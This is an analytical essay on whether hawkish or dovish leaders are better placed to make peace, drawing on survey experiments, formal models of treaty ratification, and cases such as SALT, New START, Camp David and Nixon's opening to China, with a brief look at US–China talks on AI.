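In the models, voters might prefer a conciliatory hawk because they trust the policy more or because they conclude that the hawk is really a moderate. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tests both explanations with survey experiments.

In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed 1,200 American adults, chosen to represent the population. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when tension was high between the United States and China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether he was described as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he kept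 existing policy. They then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job and answered questions about their reasons. Finally, they learned whether China had responded in a friendly way or taken advantage, and rated the president again.

Compared with keeping the existing policy, conciliation raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one, a gap of about 23 points, according to Mattes and Weeks's summary in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). The hawk still had an advantage after respondents learned the outcome. If China took advantage, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove significantly more. If China responded well, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some.

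Mattes and Weeks found support for both explanations. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The second effect could help a hawk even if voters learned nothing about China from his decision.

Because the experiment assigned the labels at random, differences in the presidents' parties or circumstances cannot explain the gap. But respondents had just read whether the president was a hawk, which real voters often don't know, and no opposition party was telling them that he had sold out. The president also withdrew the troops without getting anything in return, so an agreement that bound both sides might have met less disapproval. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The experiment also measured only opinion, which matters less when few people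 are paying attention. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on a nuclear treaty with Russia, 83% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it.

### What a dove has to pay

Senators have to vote on a treaty even when the public ignores it, and most of them know less about weapons than the president does. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) therefore examines how much more a dove would have to give up than a hawk to get the same agreement. The paper calls this difference the "ratification premium".

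In their model, each politician weighs consumption at home against influence abroad. If *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military and *f* is the rival's share, a politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

*g* is higher for hawks, who care more about influence. Suppose the country spends 30% of its resources on its military and the rival spends 20%. A senator with a *g* of 1.6 would want to spend about 37%, while a president with a *g* of 0.9 would want to spend about 22%, even if the rival cut nothing. This is why senators distrust a dove's treaty. A dovish president might sign it knowing that the rival would cheat, because it would give him an excuse for cuts he already wanted. A moderate hawk would never do so, so his signature shows that he thinks the treaty is safe.

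A dove can make an agreement more credible to voters by winning the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence, knows as much as the president and does not want unsafe cuts. In the earlier example, voters gave the dove's agreement a 0.48 chance of being good. If an independent expert would endorse 90% of good agreements and 10% of bad ones, an endorsement raises that chance to 0.89, slightly above the 0.86 for the hawk's agreement. But defence specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and they can ask for something in return for their endorsement.

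Kreps and colleagues show in their formal appendix that an endorsement can be useful evidence even when the president has paid for it. Suppose the treaty cuts deeper than the specialist likes. If he knows that the rival will comply, he will support the treaty in return for $10 billion of new weapons. If he knows that the rival will cheat, he will demand $40 billion. Other senators who see him settle for $10 billion can infer that the treaty is safe. If he received $50 billion, they should vote against the treaty, because he would support it at that price even if he knew that the rival would cheat.

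Partisanship raises the price of the specialist's support. If he belongs to the opposition and values the president's defeat as much as $15 billion of weapons, the price rises from $10 billion to $25 billion. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the specialist is holding out because he is a hawk or because he wants the president to fail. A more dovish president wants deeper cuts and pays more, until he may prefer to risk defeat or avoid a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement.

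Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. The first pair came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the second is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) and the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START).

| Agreement | President | What he gave for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Money for submarines, bombers and other forces | The Senate approved both parts by 88–2 |
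| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Growth in the defence budget of about 4% instead of 3% | Carter withdrew it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Assurances, but hardly any new commitments | No senator voted against it |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | The Senate approved it by 71–26 |

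Nixon's concessions required little sacrifice. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration had been determined to take those steps anyway. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk in Congress, also accepted Nixon's promise to correct the agreement's faults in the next one.

Jimmy Carter had far more trouble. He had spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons and had cancelled a new bomber. Jackson compared SALT II to appeasement at Munich, and the Republican leader in the Senate opposed the treaty. The administration then turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose lead other senators would follow on military matters. Nunn asked for annual increases in defence spending of at least 4% to 5% after inflation. Carter resisted in July 1979 but announced an increase of about 4% in December, two weeks before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Dan Caldwell, a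 historian of the treaty, believes the Senate would have ratified it if it had voted in the second half of August.

The later pair of treaties, SORT under Bush and New START under Obama, is closer in content. SORT limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and New START to 1,550, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts SORT cut deeper. SORT also had weaker verification. Yet Obama had to promise $80 billion for modernising the nuclear force in May 2010 and another $4.1 billion in November. Jon Kyl, the Republican he was courting, dropped out anyway, and Obama had to turn to Bob Corker for an endorsement. Michael McFaul, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

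The two Democrats paid more in these cases, but we can't tell how much of the difference was due to their being doves. In both pairs the Democrat came second, when relations with Moscow had worsened, and Obama also faced a more polarised Senate than Bush. New START contained a new inspection system, which gave senators more to question. Kreps and colleagues list 15 arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress approved them all, while Democratic presidents signed six, and the Senate approved four. With so few agreements, the difference in success rates could easily be chance, and some treaties came to a vote under a president from a different party than the one who signed them.

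What a dove offers in return for an endorsement can affect whether the rival feels reassured. A new motorway for his state would not help an endorser argue that a treaty is safe, so he usually asks for weapons that the treaty does not cover. A dove may therefore promise the rival restraint in one area while winning support at home with an arms build-up in another. Moscow seems not to have objected to what Carter and Obama offered, but a more suspicious rival might decide that the build-up made it unsafe to cut its own weapons.

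### Worn-out labels and missing voters

A hawk can also lose his reputation for toughness. If hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks. In the first example, if voters came to believe that the hawk would propose a bad agreement with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, the chance that his agreement was good would fall from 0.86 to 0.5. Cukierman and Tommasi answer that reversals are rare in their model because they follow extreme and unlikely circumstances. Kreps and colleagues offer another explanation for why the labels survive. Voters hear that a dove has signed an arms treaty but seldom hear about the new weapons he accepted in exchange, so he keeps his dovish image even if total military spending rises.

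A hawk's reversal is persuasive because it is rare, so it suits a single dramatic opening better than the long series of small steps that Osgood recommended. By the fifth or sixth concession, his reputation as a hawk helps him less. He then has to persuade people by showing that the earlier steps worked, which a dove with the same results could also do.

The historical evidence only partly supports the hawk's advantage. In a review of the research, Goldfien finds several studies in which cooperation won more support at home when hawks pursued it, and others in which voters punished leaders for cooperating too much with a rival. But many leaders act as their reputations suggest, and doves sometimes pursue diplomacy when they are far enough ahead in the polls to take the political risk. The well-known cases of hawks making peace attract attention because they are surprising, so a list of them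 cannot show that hawks make peace more often than doves.

Scholars disagree about which leaders were hawks. Cukierman and Tommasi count Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who made peace with Israel in the late 1970s, as a hawk because he had led a relatively effective war against it. Goldfien counts Sadat and Mikhail Gorbachev as doves, and argues that both could act on their preference for diplomacy because they did not have to win competitive elections. Their negotiating partners, Menachem Begin of Israel and Ronald Reagan, faced voters and needed their hawkish reputations.

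Goldfien concludes that the hawk's advantage depends on electoral accountability, the ability of voters to remove a leader from office. An autocrat may still have to satisfy generals or party officials, but they tend to know a good deal about foreign affairs, so they have less need to judge a policy by the leanings of the leader who proposes it. If Goldfien is right, a hawkish reputation would help an American president sell an agreement at home far more than it would help a Chinese leader.

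## Why a rival may doubt a hawk's offer

The hawkish reputation that helps a president win support at home for an offer can work against him with the rival, whose response he still needs. The rival has to judge whether he means what he says, whereas his voters want to know whether the agreement is wise. After watching him favour pressure for years, the rival may think he now believes restraint serves his country better, or it may suspect that he wants to exploit it once it lowers its guard. A dove's gesture arouses less suspicion because it fits what the rival already believes about him.

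### What a gesture adds to a reputation

Suppose the rival thinks a hawk is sincere with probability 0.2 and a dove with probability 0.6. Suppose also that a sincere leader would close a military base near the rival's border with probability 0.8, and an insincere one with probability 0.3. Of every 100 hawks, 16 would be sincere and close a base, and 24 would be insincere and close one. A rival that sees a hawk close a base should put the probability that he is sincere at 16 out of 40, or 0.40. The same calculation for a dove gives 48 out of 60, or 0.80.

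Now suppose the leader closes five bases instead of one. Sincere leaders would still do this with probability 0.8, but insincere ones only with probability 0.05, because they would lose forces they meant to use.

| Rival's belief that the leader is sincere | Hawk | Dove | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gesture | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After the small gesture | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| After the costlier gesture | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

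The small gesture raises both beliefs equally, so the hawk stays as far behind as before. The larger one should narrow the gap, because the rival has more doubts about the hawk that it can remove. This holds even if sincere leaders are also more reluctant to close five bases. If they would close them with probability 0.4, the beliefs would be 0.67 for the hawk and 0.92 for the other leader.

Whether the rival responds also depends on its trust threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it would respond to a small gesture from a dove but not from a hawk, and to a costlier gesture from either. At 0.83, it would respond only to a costlier gesture from a dove.

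### Two experiments on Arctic bases

Past cases are a poor test of this reasoning. Doves run a greater risk at home when they offer peace, so they may do it only when they expect the rival to welcome the offer. Doves' record would then look good even if rivals trusted hawks just as much. Mattes and Weeks, who had already used experiments to test the hawk's advantage with American voters, therefore ran two more survey experiments in the United States in April and May 2021. They published the results in 2022.

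Respondents read about a fictional Russian president in 2027, when Russia and the United States were competing in the Arctic. Half read that he had a reputation for favouring military solutions over diplomatic ones, and half read the reverse. He then announced that he was closing either one Russian base or most of them, and that he would consider closing more. The American president's party and outlook also varied at random, so that respondents would not guess them from what the Russian did. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more American bases in the Arctic, keep the same number or reduce it. Mattes and Weeks counted only a reduction as reciprocation.

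The two surveys differed mainly in which country was stronger in the region. In one, with 2,186 respondents, the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven, and the Russian president closed either one or five Russian bases. In the other, with 2,389 respondents, Russia had nine bases and the United States had seven, and he closed either one or seven.

| | US stronger, small gesture | US stronger, costlier gesture | US weaker, small gesture | US weaker, costlier gesture |
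|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would reciprocate, hawk and dove combined | 37% | 45% | 18% | 44% |
| Extra support when the leader was a dove | 16 points | 12 points | 3 points | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger, about 30% of respondents would reciprocate a hawk's small gesture, and 16 percentage points more would reciprocate a dove's. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to agree that the dove wanted peace. Both results fit the theory. But when the gesture was larger, the gap in support for reciprocating fell from 16 to 12 points and the gap in perceived sincerity fell only from 31 to 28, and neither change was statistically significant.

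The larger gesture removed more than half of the gap in belief in the worked example, but only about a tenth in the experiment. The comparison is loose because the survey recorded how many people thought the leader wanted peace, not how likely each person thought it was. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate narrowing, and Mattes and Weeks accept that an even larger sacrifice might eliminate the gap. But closing five of seven bases is already more than most governments would offer a rival without getting something in return.

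When the United States was weaker, the leader's reputation made almost no difference to whether respondents would reciprocate the small gesture. About 17% would do so for a hawk, and fewer than three points more would do so for a dove. Respondents still saw the dove as more sincere, again by 31 points, but they did not think a rival's sincerity was reason enough to close American bases while Russia still had more. After the larger gesture, which left Russia with two bases against America's seven, support for reciprocating was far higher, and the dove's six-point advantage was statistically significant.

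A high trust threshold would produce much the same pattern. People who feel exposed ignore small gestures from everyone, so a leader's reputation matters only when the gesture is large. Closing seven bases probably also lowered the threshold, because it left the United States with less to lose if the Russian president was lying.

Mattes and Weeks checked two other explanations and found support for neither. People might prefer to answer a dove because he looks easier to exploit, or a hawk because they fear what he will do if they refuse.

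The experiments asked members of the American public about fictional leaders whose reputations they had learned a minute earlier. Government officials might react differently. Mattes and Weeks looked separately at respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics, and found much the same reactions. But real officials also have intelligence reports, which could make them rely less on reputation, and long experience of the foreign leader, which could make them rely on it more. They may also know that hawks find it easier to win support for agreements at home. Mattes and Weeks expect people in other countries, including autocracies, to be similarly sceptical of foreign hawks, but they have not tested this. The foreign leader in their story led a non-democracy, so the experiments did not measure how a rival would see an elected hawk.

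### Why a larger sacrifice may not persuade

Models of costly signals usually assume that both sides agree on how large a sacrifice a gesture involves. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) questions this assumption. People tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss what doesn't, so the same sacrifice can look large to one observer and trivial to another.

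This could explain why closing more bases did so little for the hawk. Suppose an official hears that a dove has closed five bases and accepts that the sacrifice was real. Her belief that the dove is sincere rises to 0.96, as before. When a hawk does the same, she suspects that the bases were obsolete and that an insincere leader would have closed them with probability 0.3. Her belief that the hawk is sincere rises only to 0.40, and the gap between the two leaders widens to 56 points. Mattes and Weeks did not test this explanation. If it is right, a hawk should choose a sacrifice whose size the rival can check, for example by letting the rival's inspectors watch the demolition.

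Suspicion can also grow because bad news affects people more than good news. Psychologists call this the negativity bias, and *Bad World* (Johnson and Tierney, 2019) applies it to international politics. It draws on laboratory studies in which people found an angry face among happy ones faster than a happy face among angry ones. In another study, the median participant would forgive a murderer only after he had saved 25 lives, each time risking his own. Research on the Israeli-Palestinian peace process between 1995 and 2003 found that the Israeli public's expectations fell significantly when the media presented conditions as getting worse, but reports of improvement had no significant effect.

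The bias can make a balanced record look insincere. Suppose that sincere governments make friendly moves three-quarters of the time and hostile moves a quarter of the time, and that insincere governments do the opposite. An even-handed observer who starts with a belief of 0.2 that a government is sincere would return to 0.2 after one friendly move and one hostile move. An observer who counts each hostile move twice would go from 0.2 to 0.43 after the friendly move, then down to 0.08 after the hostile one. After another such pair, the belief would be 0.03. A president who makes one concession and imposes one new sanction every few months could therefore lose the rival's trust while believing that he was keeping it steady.

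Johnson and Tierney find the same tendency in American policy during the Cold War. John Foster Dulles, Secretary of State in the 1950s, took signs of Soviet accommodation as evidence of weakness and a reason for more pressure. When the Soviet Union reduced its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, Washington's view of Soviet motives did not improve.

A state that overlooks a threat may lose more than one that imagines a threat. That is a reason to require more confidence in a rival's sincerity before trusting it, but not to misjudge how likely the rival is to be sincere. Johnson and Tierney reject the defense of exaggerated fear as sensible caution, arguing that such fear is often strong enough to harm the state that feels it. They add that the archives contain little or no evidence of leaders deliberately overrating dangers.

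The laboratory evidence for the bias is strong, but finding an angry face in a crowd is very different from assessing a rival's arms policy. Much of the evidence from world politics consists of cases in which fear proved excessive, and Johnson and Tierney discuss Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who negotiated with Hitler, as a possible case of the opposite error. Trust will probably grow more slowly than the calculations above imply, though it is unclear by how much. The bias would make reassurance harder for doves too, but especially for hawks because they usually have a longer record of hostile statements for the rival to remember.

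### A partner who can deliver

Goldfien accepts that rivals find doves more sincere, but argues that they also want a partner who can carry out an agreement. A sincere leader is of little use to a rival if his own legislature rejects the agreement. A hawk's credibility with voters matters only where leaders face elections, so a rival has reason to value an elected hawk despite his record. Among unelected leaders, it will prefer a dove because he wants a deal.

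The following table gives sincerity and the ability to deliver separate probabilities. For sincerity, it uses the beliefs that followed the small gesture. For the ability to deliver, it assumes that an elected hawk could get an agreement accepted at home with probability 0.9, an elected dove with probability 0.4, and an unelected leader of either kind with probability 0.9. If the two qualities are independent, the chance of an agreement that works is the product of their probabilities.

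| | Sincere | Able to deliver | Agreement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected hawk | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Elected dove | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Unelected hawk | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Unelected dove | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The preference for an unelected dove is large, but the preference for an elected hawk is small and easily reversed. The elected dove becomes the better partner once his probability of delivering exceeds 0.45. Goldfien's argument about elected hawks is therefore most convincing when domestic obstacles are high, as with a treaty that must pass the Senate. It is weaker for an agreement that a president can carry out alone, since a dove could then deliver almost as well. A gesture that required a greater sacrifice would help the hawk more, if the rival takes it at face value. With beliefs of 0.80 for the hawk and 0.96 for the dove, the chance of a working agreement would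 be 0.72 with the elected hawk and 0.38 with the elected dove.

Mattes and Weeks reach a similar conclusion about pairs of leaders. They suggest the best combination may be a hawk in the country where peace meets more domestic opposition and a dove in the country where it meets less, and they give Reagan and Gorbachev as an example. Goldfien uses that case too, and also tests his argument on an agreement between Egypt and Israel.

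### Begin and Sadat

Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt when Gamal Abdel Nasser died in 1970. At Nasser's funeral, he told the American representative that he wanted peace and would go to any lengths to get it. A few months later, he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord with Israel that would reopen the Suez Canal. Goldfien counts Sadat as a dove on this evidence. Goldfien classifies leaders by what they said and believed before the peace process began, because they may later act against type.

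Menachem Begin had led the Irgun, a Jewish paramilitary organisation, before Israel's independence. When he won the 1977 election, *Time* magazine called him a "superhawk", and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected a major shift in Israeli policy.

Begin's reputation did not deter Sadat. Two years before the election, Sadat had complained to the American ambassador that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. Henry Kissinger, who had mediated between the two countries, recalled Sadat's view that a strong Israeli leader would make peace, rather than an affable one. In September 1977 Sadat sent his deputy prime minister to meet secretly in Morocco with Moshe Dayan, a member of Begin's government. In November Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

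Public opinion had little effect on Sadat. Security men broke up student protests against his trip, and when several foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned during the negotiations, he largely acted as his own foreign minister. Opinion mattered a good deal in Israel. Begin offered to withdraw from most of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967, and many Israelis reasoned that if even he accepted this, there was no alternative. Just before the Knesset voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75% of the public supported them.

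Sadat's behaviour also convinced the Israeli government that it had someone to negotiate with. After his visit, Begin and other senior officials spoke of his sincerity. Sadat was also ready to make a separate agreement that put less emphasis on Palestinian national aspirations, so Begin did not have to give up what he considered non-negotiable. Israel returned the Sinai, and Egypt normalised relations and opened the Suez Canal to Israeli ships. Relations remained cold, but the two countries have not fought since.

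The case shows that a rival can value a hawk for his influence at home. The 2021 surveys could not detect this because their questions covered only the gesture. The case is weaker evidence that Sadat's reputation as a dove won Israel over. He had launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, so Israelis had good reason to doubt him in early 1977. His flight to Jerusalem was itself a credible signal because it exposed him to anger at home and across the Arab world, and the Israelis may have been responding to it more than to his record.

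Goldfien chose two pairs of countries that differed in most other respects. Israel and Egypt shared a border and had a territorial dispute, while the United States and the Soviet Union had no comparable border or dispute. Gorbachev had to satisfy other Soviet leaders, while Sadat had much more personal control. Both rivalries ended under an elected hawk and an unelected dove, so the differences between them cannot easily explain the outcome. But because both cases are successes, they cannot show how often the same pairing of leaders fails. Goldfien proposes a study of all rivalries as the next step.

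Other examples are mixed. Israel made peace in the 1990s with King Hussein of Jordan, whom Goldfien calls a dove, but not with the hawkish Hafez al-Assad of Syria. This fits his theory, although Israel also held the Golan Heights, which Assad wanted back. Mattes and Weeks list failed overtures by hawks, including Fidel Castro's to the United States and Deng Xiaoping's to India. Their examples of successful doves include Willy Brandt of West Germany and Kim Dae-jung of South Korea. Both led democracies, so under Goldfien's theory they should have been at a disadvantage. He presents it as a claim about likelihoods, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

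### Concessions that keep a dove in office

A rival may also have reason to offer an elected dove more than it would offer a hawk. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that this happens when the dove faces a hawkish opposition. If the dove wins no concessions, voters may replace him with someone tougher, whom the rival would then have to deal with. By conceding more now, the rival can help the dove stay in office.

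Suppose that having the dove in office after the next election is worth 10 more to a rival than having the hawk, and that a concession raises the dove's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The concession is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the rival, in addition to anything it gets in exchange. If the opposition were just as dovish, this extra value would disappear. By the same reasoning, a rival facing a hawkish president and a dovish opposition might hold back, because a successful agreement could help the hawk win.

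Clare reports that his empirical results support the argument, and he concludes that doves do better in negotiations because they have more leverage rather than because they are more conciliatory. The premise that a dove might lose office to a hawk is most plausible when relations are tense. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* points out that people prefer hawkish politicians when they face an external threat, so hawks' and doves' political prospects should diverge as conflict becomes more likely. But tension can also leave a dove so unlikely to keep office that a concession would help him little. If it would raise his chances only from 10% to 15%, it would be worth just 0.5 to the rival, which might do better to save it for his successor.

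Clare therefore expects doves to do well abroad for a different reason than Mattes and Weeks do. In Clare's account, a rival makes concessions because it fears the next government, while respondents in the Arctic experiments were more willing to reciprocate because they believed the current leader. The difference matters for how long cooperation lasts, because a rival that concedes only to influence an election may lose interest in cooperating afterward, unless it has also come to trust the winner.

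### An elected president and Xi Jinping

Goldfien ends by applying his theory to the present rivalries with China and Russia. He suggests that ending them may take a relatively hawkish Western leader, and that it could be just as important for dovish leaders to emerge in Moscow or Beijing. On this view, an American president with a hawkish reputation would offer Xi Jinping a better chance that an agreement would survive opposition in Washington. Mao Zedong made the same point when he told Nixon he preferred to deal with rightists.

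The theory also depends on whether Xi is a hawk or a dove, and Goldfien does not classify him. Goldfien's method would require evidence of what Xi believed before he became leader in 2012 and in his first years in power. Xi's later offers on AI could not settle the question, because hawks sometimes make conciliatory offers. If the early evidence showed that he was a dove, he and a hawkish president would be the pairing the theory rates highest. If it showed that he was a hawk, the president might be able to deliver an agreement, but Americans would doubt Xi's sincerity as the respondents doubted the Russian hawk's. In the table above, the chance of a working agreement with him would then be half as large.

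The rivalry between the United States and China differs from Goldfien's cases in ways that make any prediction uncertain. He studies rapprochement between states with little diplomatic contact, but these two countries already trade heavily and their leaders meet. They could agree on some limits to AI and still remain rivals in most respects. The Soviet Union was also losing power when Gorbachev sought agreements, which gave it a reason to compromise that China may not have.

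The hawk's value as a partner depends on elections, which constrain some presidents more than others. A second-term president, such as Donald Trump, cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. He may still need a hawkish reputation to win votes in Congress, but he could leave office before an agreement takes full effect. Beijing would then have to judge whether his successor would keep it, and could infer little about that from the former president's reputation for toughness.

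One can also doubt Goldfien's assumption that the officials around an unelected leader can judge an agreement for themselves. The assumption is plausible for agreements on troop withdrawals and borders but less certain for frontier AI, where a senior party official may not know whether a proposed limit would leave China exposed. If officials can't tell, a Chinese leader with a reputation for toughness might persuade his colleagues more easily than a dove could, much as an American hawk does with voters.

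Relative power may matter more than either man's reputation. Mattes and Weeks suggest that American strength could make it harder to persuade rivals to relax their defences, because people in the weaker country feel unable to reciprocate. China trails the United States in both frontier models and chips. If Chinese officials reacted as the Americans did when Russia had more bases, they would refuse to reciprocate a small gesture, even from a president they believed. A gesture large enough to change the balance, such as letting China buy the most advanced chips in large numbers, might get a response, but it would be much harder for the president to defend at home.

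## Nixon's opening to China

Historians can now use declassified American records, and some Chinese ones, to check whether Richard Nixon's hawkish reputation protected him at home when he sought better relations with China, and whether it helped or hurt him in Beijing.

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States and China had almost no relations. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and the defeated government of Chiang Kai-shek had moved to Taiwan. The United States still recognised Chiang's government as the government of all China and had a defence treaty with it. American and Chinese diplomats met occasionally in Warsaw but achieved nothing.

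### War on the Ussuri

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed 30 to 50 men. Soviet forces struck back on 15 March, and Soviet radio hinted at nuclear war. After another bloody clash in August, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the American record of the conversation. The State Department dismissed the question as a curiosity, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

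A common enemy did not make Washington and Beijing trust each other. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union was "by no means a disaster for the US", since Soviet strikes might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders suspected this kind of thinking. In August they ordered the border provinces to prepare for attacks by both the Americans and the Soviets. Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, believed that Washington was waiting for China and the Soviet Union to fight so that it could join the winning side late. Nixon had told his advisers that he would not "gang up" on China with Moscow, but Beijing did not hear this clearly until the autumn.

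Mao had meanwhile asked four marshals, who had all fallen from favour during the Cultural Revolution, to study China's position. *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, by Chen and Wilson, introduces and annotates an English translation of two of their reports. In September the marshals wrote that Moscow's decision on whether to attack depended largely on the American attitude, and that Soviet leaders feared China might side with the United States. One of the marshals, Chen Yi, added some ideas he called "wild". He suggested that China propose talks at ministerial level or higher, set no preconditions, and let those talks settle the Taiwan question gradually.

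### Gestures that required little sacrifice

Nixon's early signals contradicted each other. His inaugural address promised an era of negotiation, and Mao had it printed in the party newspaper. But a week after the address, Nixon told reporters that he would not change his policy towards China until China changed, and in March he justified a new missile defence system partly by the danger of a Chinese attack.

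In the summer of 1969, Nixon eased restrictions on travel to and trade with China. This was a small concession. According to the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*, the previous administration had already been approving travel for virtually everyone except tourists. The change exposed him to little criticism and brought no direct answer from China. That summer, Zhou Enlai refused a visit from Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, because of the American presence in Taiwan.

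Ending the navy's patrol of the Taiwan Strait was more visible. A State Department summary records that Chiang's government protested vigorously, so Nixon risked trouble with its American supporters. Kissinger, communicating through Pakistan, presented the withdrawal of two destroyers to the Chinese as an important concession. But Washington had already decided to withdraw them to save money, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. If Beijing had known this, it should have learned nothing about American intentions from the gesture, since a hostile government with the same budget would have withdrawn the ships too.

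Beijing apparently took the offer at face value. Chinese officials were already considering releasing two American sailors who had strayed into their waters, and after the message arrived, Mao approved the release and new talks in Warsaw. Kertzer and colleagues warned that a rival may underrate a sacrifice, but China seems to have overrated this one. China cancelled the next Warsaw meeting, however, when American troops invaded Cambodia in the spring of 1970.

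### The back channel and the secret trip

Nixon and Kissinger then relied on Yahya Khan, the ruler of Pakistan, to carry messages. The messages required no sacrifice and both sides could deny them, but a leak would have alerted Taiwan, Moscow and Nixon's critics at home. The channel was also slow. On 16 December 1970 the White House answered a message from Zhou; Beijing received the answer on 5 January 1971, and Zhou's reply did not reach Washington until 27 April (Burr 2002).

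While Washington waited, China invited an American table tennis team to Beijing, and Nixon spoke publicly of wanting to visit. The invitation risked exposing Mao to the charge China had long made against the Soviet Union, that it had betrayed the revolution. Kissinger told Nixon by telephone that Moscow was now using the contacts with capitalists against the Chinese (*Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*, transcribed by Hughes, Garrity and colleagues).

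In July 1971 Kissinger flew to Pakistan, pretended to be ill and left for Beijing before dawn. A member of his party recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that Kissinger had developed a real stomach ache in India a few days earlier, and had to hide it because the plan was for him to feign illness in Pakistan.

In Beijing on 9 July, Kissinger told Zhou that the United States did not favour "two Chinas" or an independent Taiwan. He promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on the island once the Vietnam War ended, and said he expected the two governments to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. In reply, Zhou called the prospect of such relations "hopeful" for the first time.

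Nixon could still have gone back on these promises, and he would not have to keep the main ones until after the Vietnam War and the 1972 election. But they put him at political risk immediately, because Zhou could have made them public. Kissinger clearly understood the danger. He claimed in his memoirs that the first meeting had touched on Taiwan only briefly, although the subject fills about nine of the 46 pages in the meeting's record.

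Much of the harm from the opening fell on America's allies. Washington had agreed to coordinate its China policy with Japan but gave it no advance notice of the trip, which helped to sour relations for years. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) also describes how Kissinger planned a second visit to Beijing that autumn, just as United Nations members were about to decide which Chinese government should hold China's seat. George H. W. Bush, the American ambassador to the UN, asked Nixon to change the date because the trip would hurt his campaign for Taiwan. Nixon refused, and on 25 October the General Assembly admitted Beijing and expelled Chiang's government.

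### A week in February

Nixon arrived in China on 21 February 1972. He told Zhou privately that Taiwan was part of China and that he would not support any movement for its independence, although he wanted a peaceful settlement. Burr (2003), in *Nixon's Trip to China*, notes that no president publicly stated this position on independence until Bill Clinton did so in 1998.

Nixon also promised to oppose any Soviet aggression against China. This promise was close to empty. Kissinger's staff had once looked into what the United States could do in such a war, and their only proposal was a United Nations resolution.

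Kissinger provided better evidence on 23 February, when he gave Marshal Ye Jianying detailed figures on the Soviet divisions, aircraft and missiles near China's border. Six months earlier, the Soviet ambassador had said he suspected Washington of passing on such information, and Kissinger had assured him that he would never do anything so "amateurish". News of the briefing could therefore have damaged Nixon's arms talks with Moscow if it had leaked, and a government secretly working with Moscow would have been unlikely to take that risk. Ye called the briefing an "important indication" of American willingness to improve relations.

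The briefing was weaker evidence of friendship, because a government that only wanted to frighten China into opposing the Soviet Union would have handed over the same figures. Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, had been stressing the Soviet threat in their talks with Zhou. Haig went too far in January 1972, when he said that China's "viability" was an American interest. Zhou retorted that a country that depended on outsiders for its survival would be a "protectorate or colony".

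The visit ended with the Shanghai Communiqué, most of which Kissinger and Zhou had written in October, in seven drafts over nearly ten hours. Kissinger wanted to stress agreement, but Zhou insisted that each side state its disagreements openly. On Taiwan, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait considered the island part of one China. It said it did not challenge this position, but did not say which government ruled that one China. It also said that withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan was an ultimate objective, but set no date.

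### Weighing four explanations

The Soviet threat best explains the timing of the opening. In the earlier illustration, a trustworthy state got a payoff of 4 from mutual restraint and needed to be 50% sure of its rival before holding back. Suppose a third country threatens both states, and mutual restraint frees troops to face that greater danger, raising the payoff from 4 to 6. Each state then needs to be only 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, sure of the other, so it can take a chance on its rival while still distrusting it.

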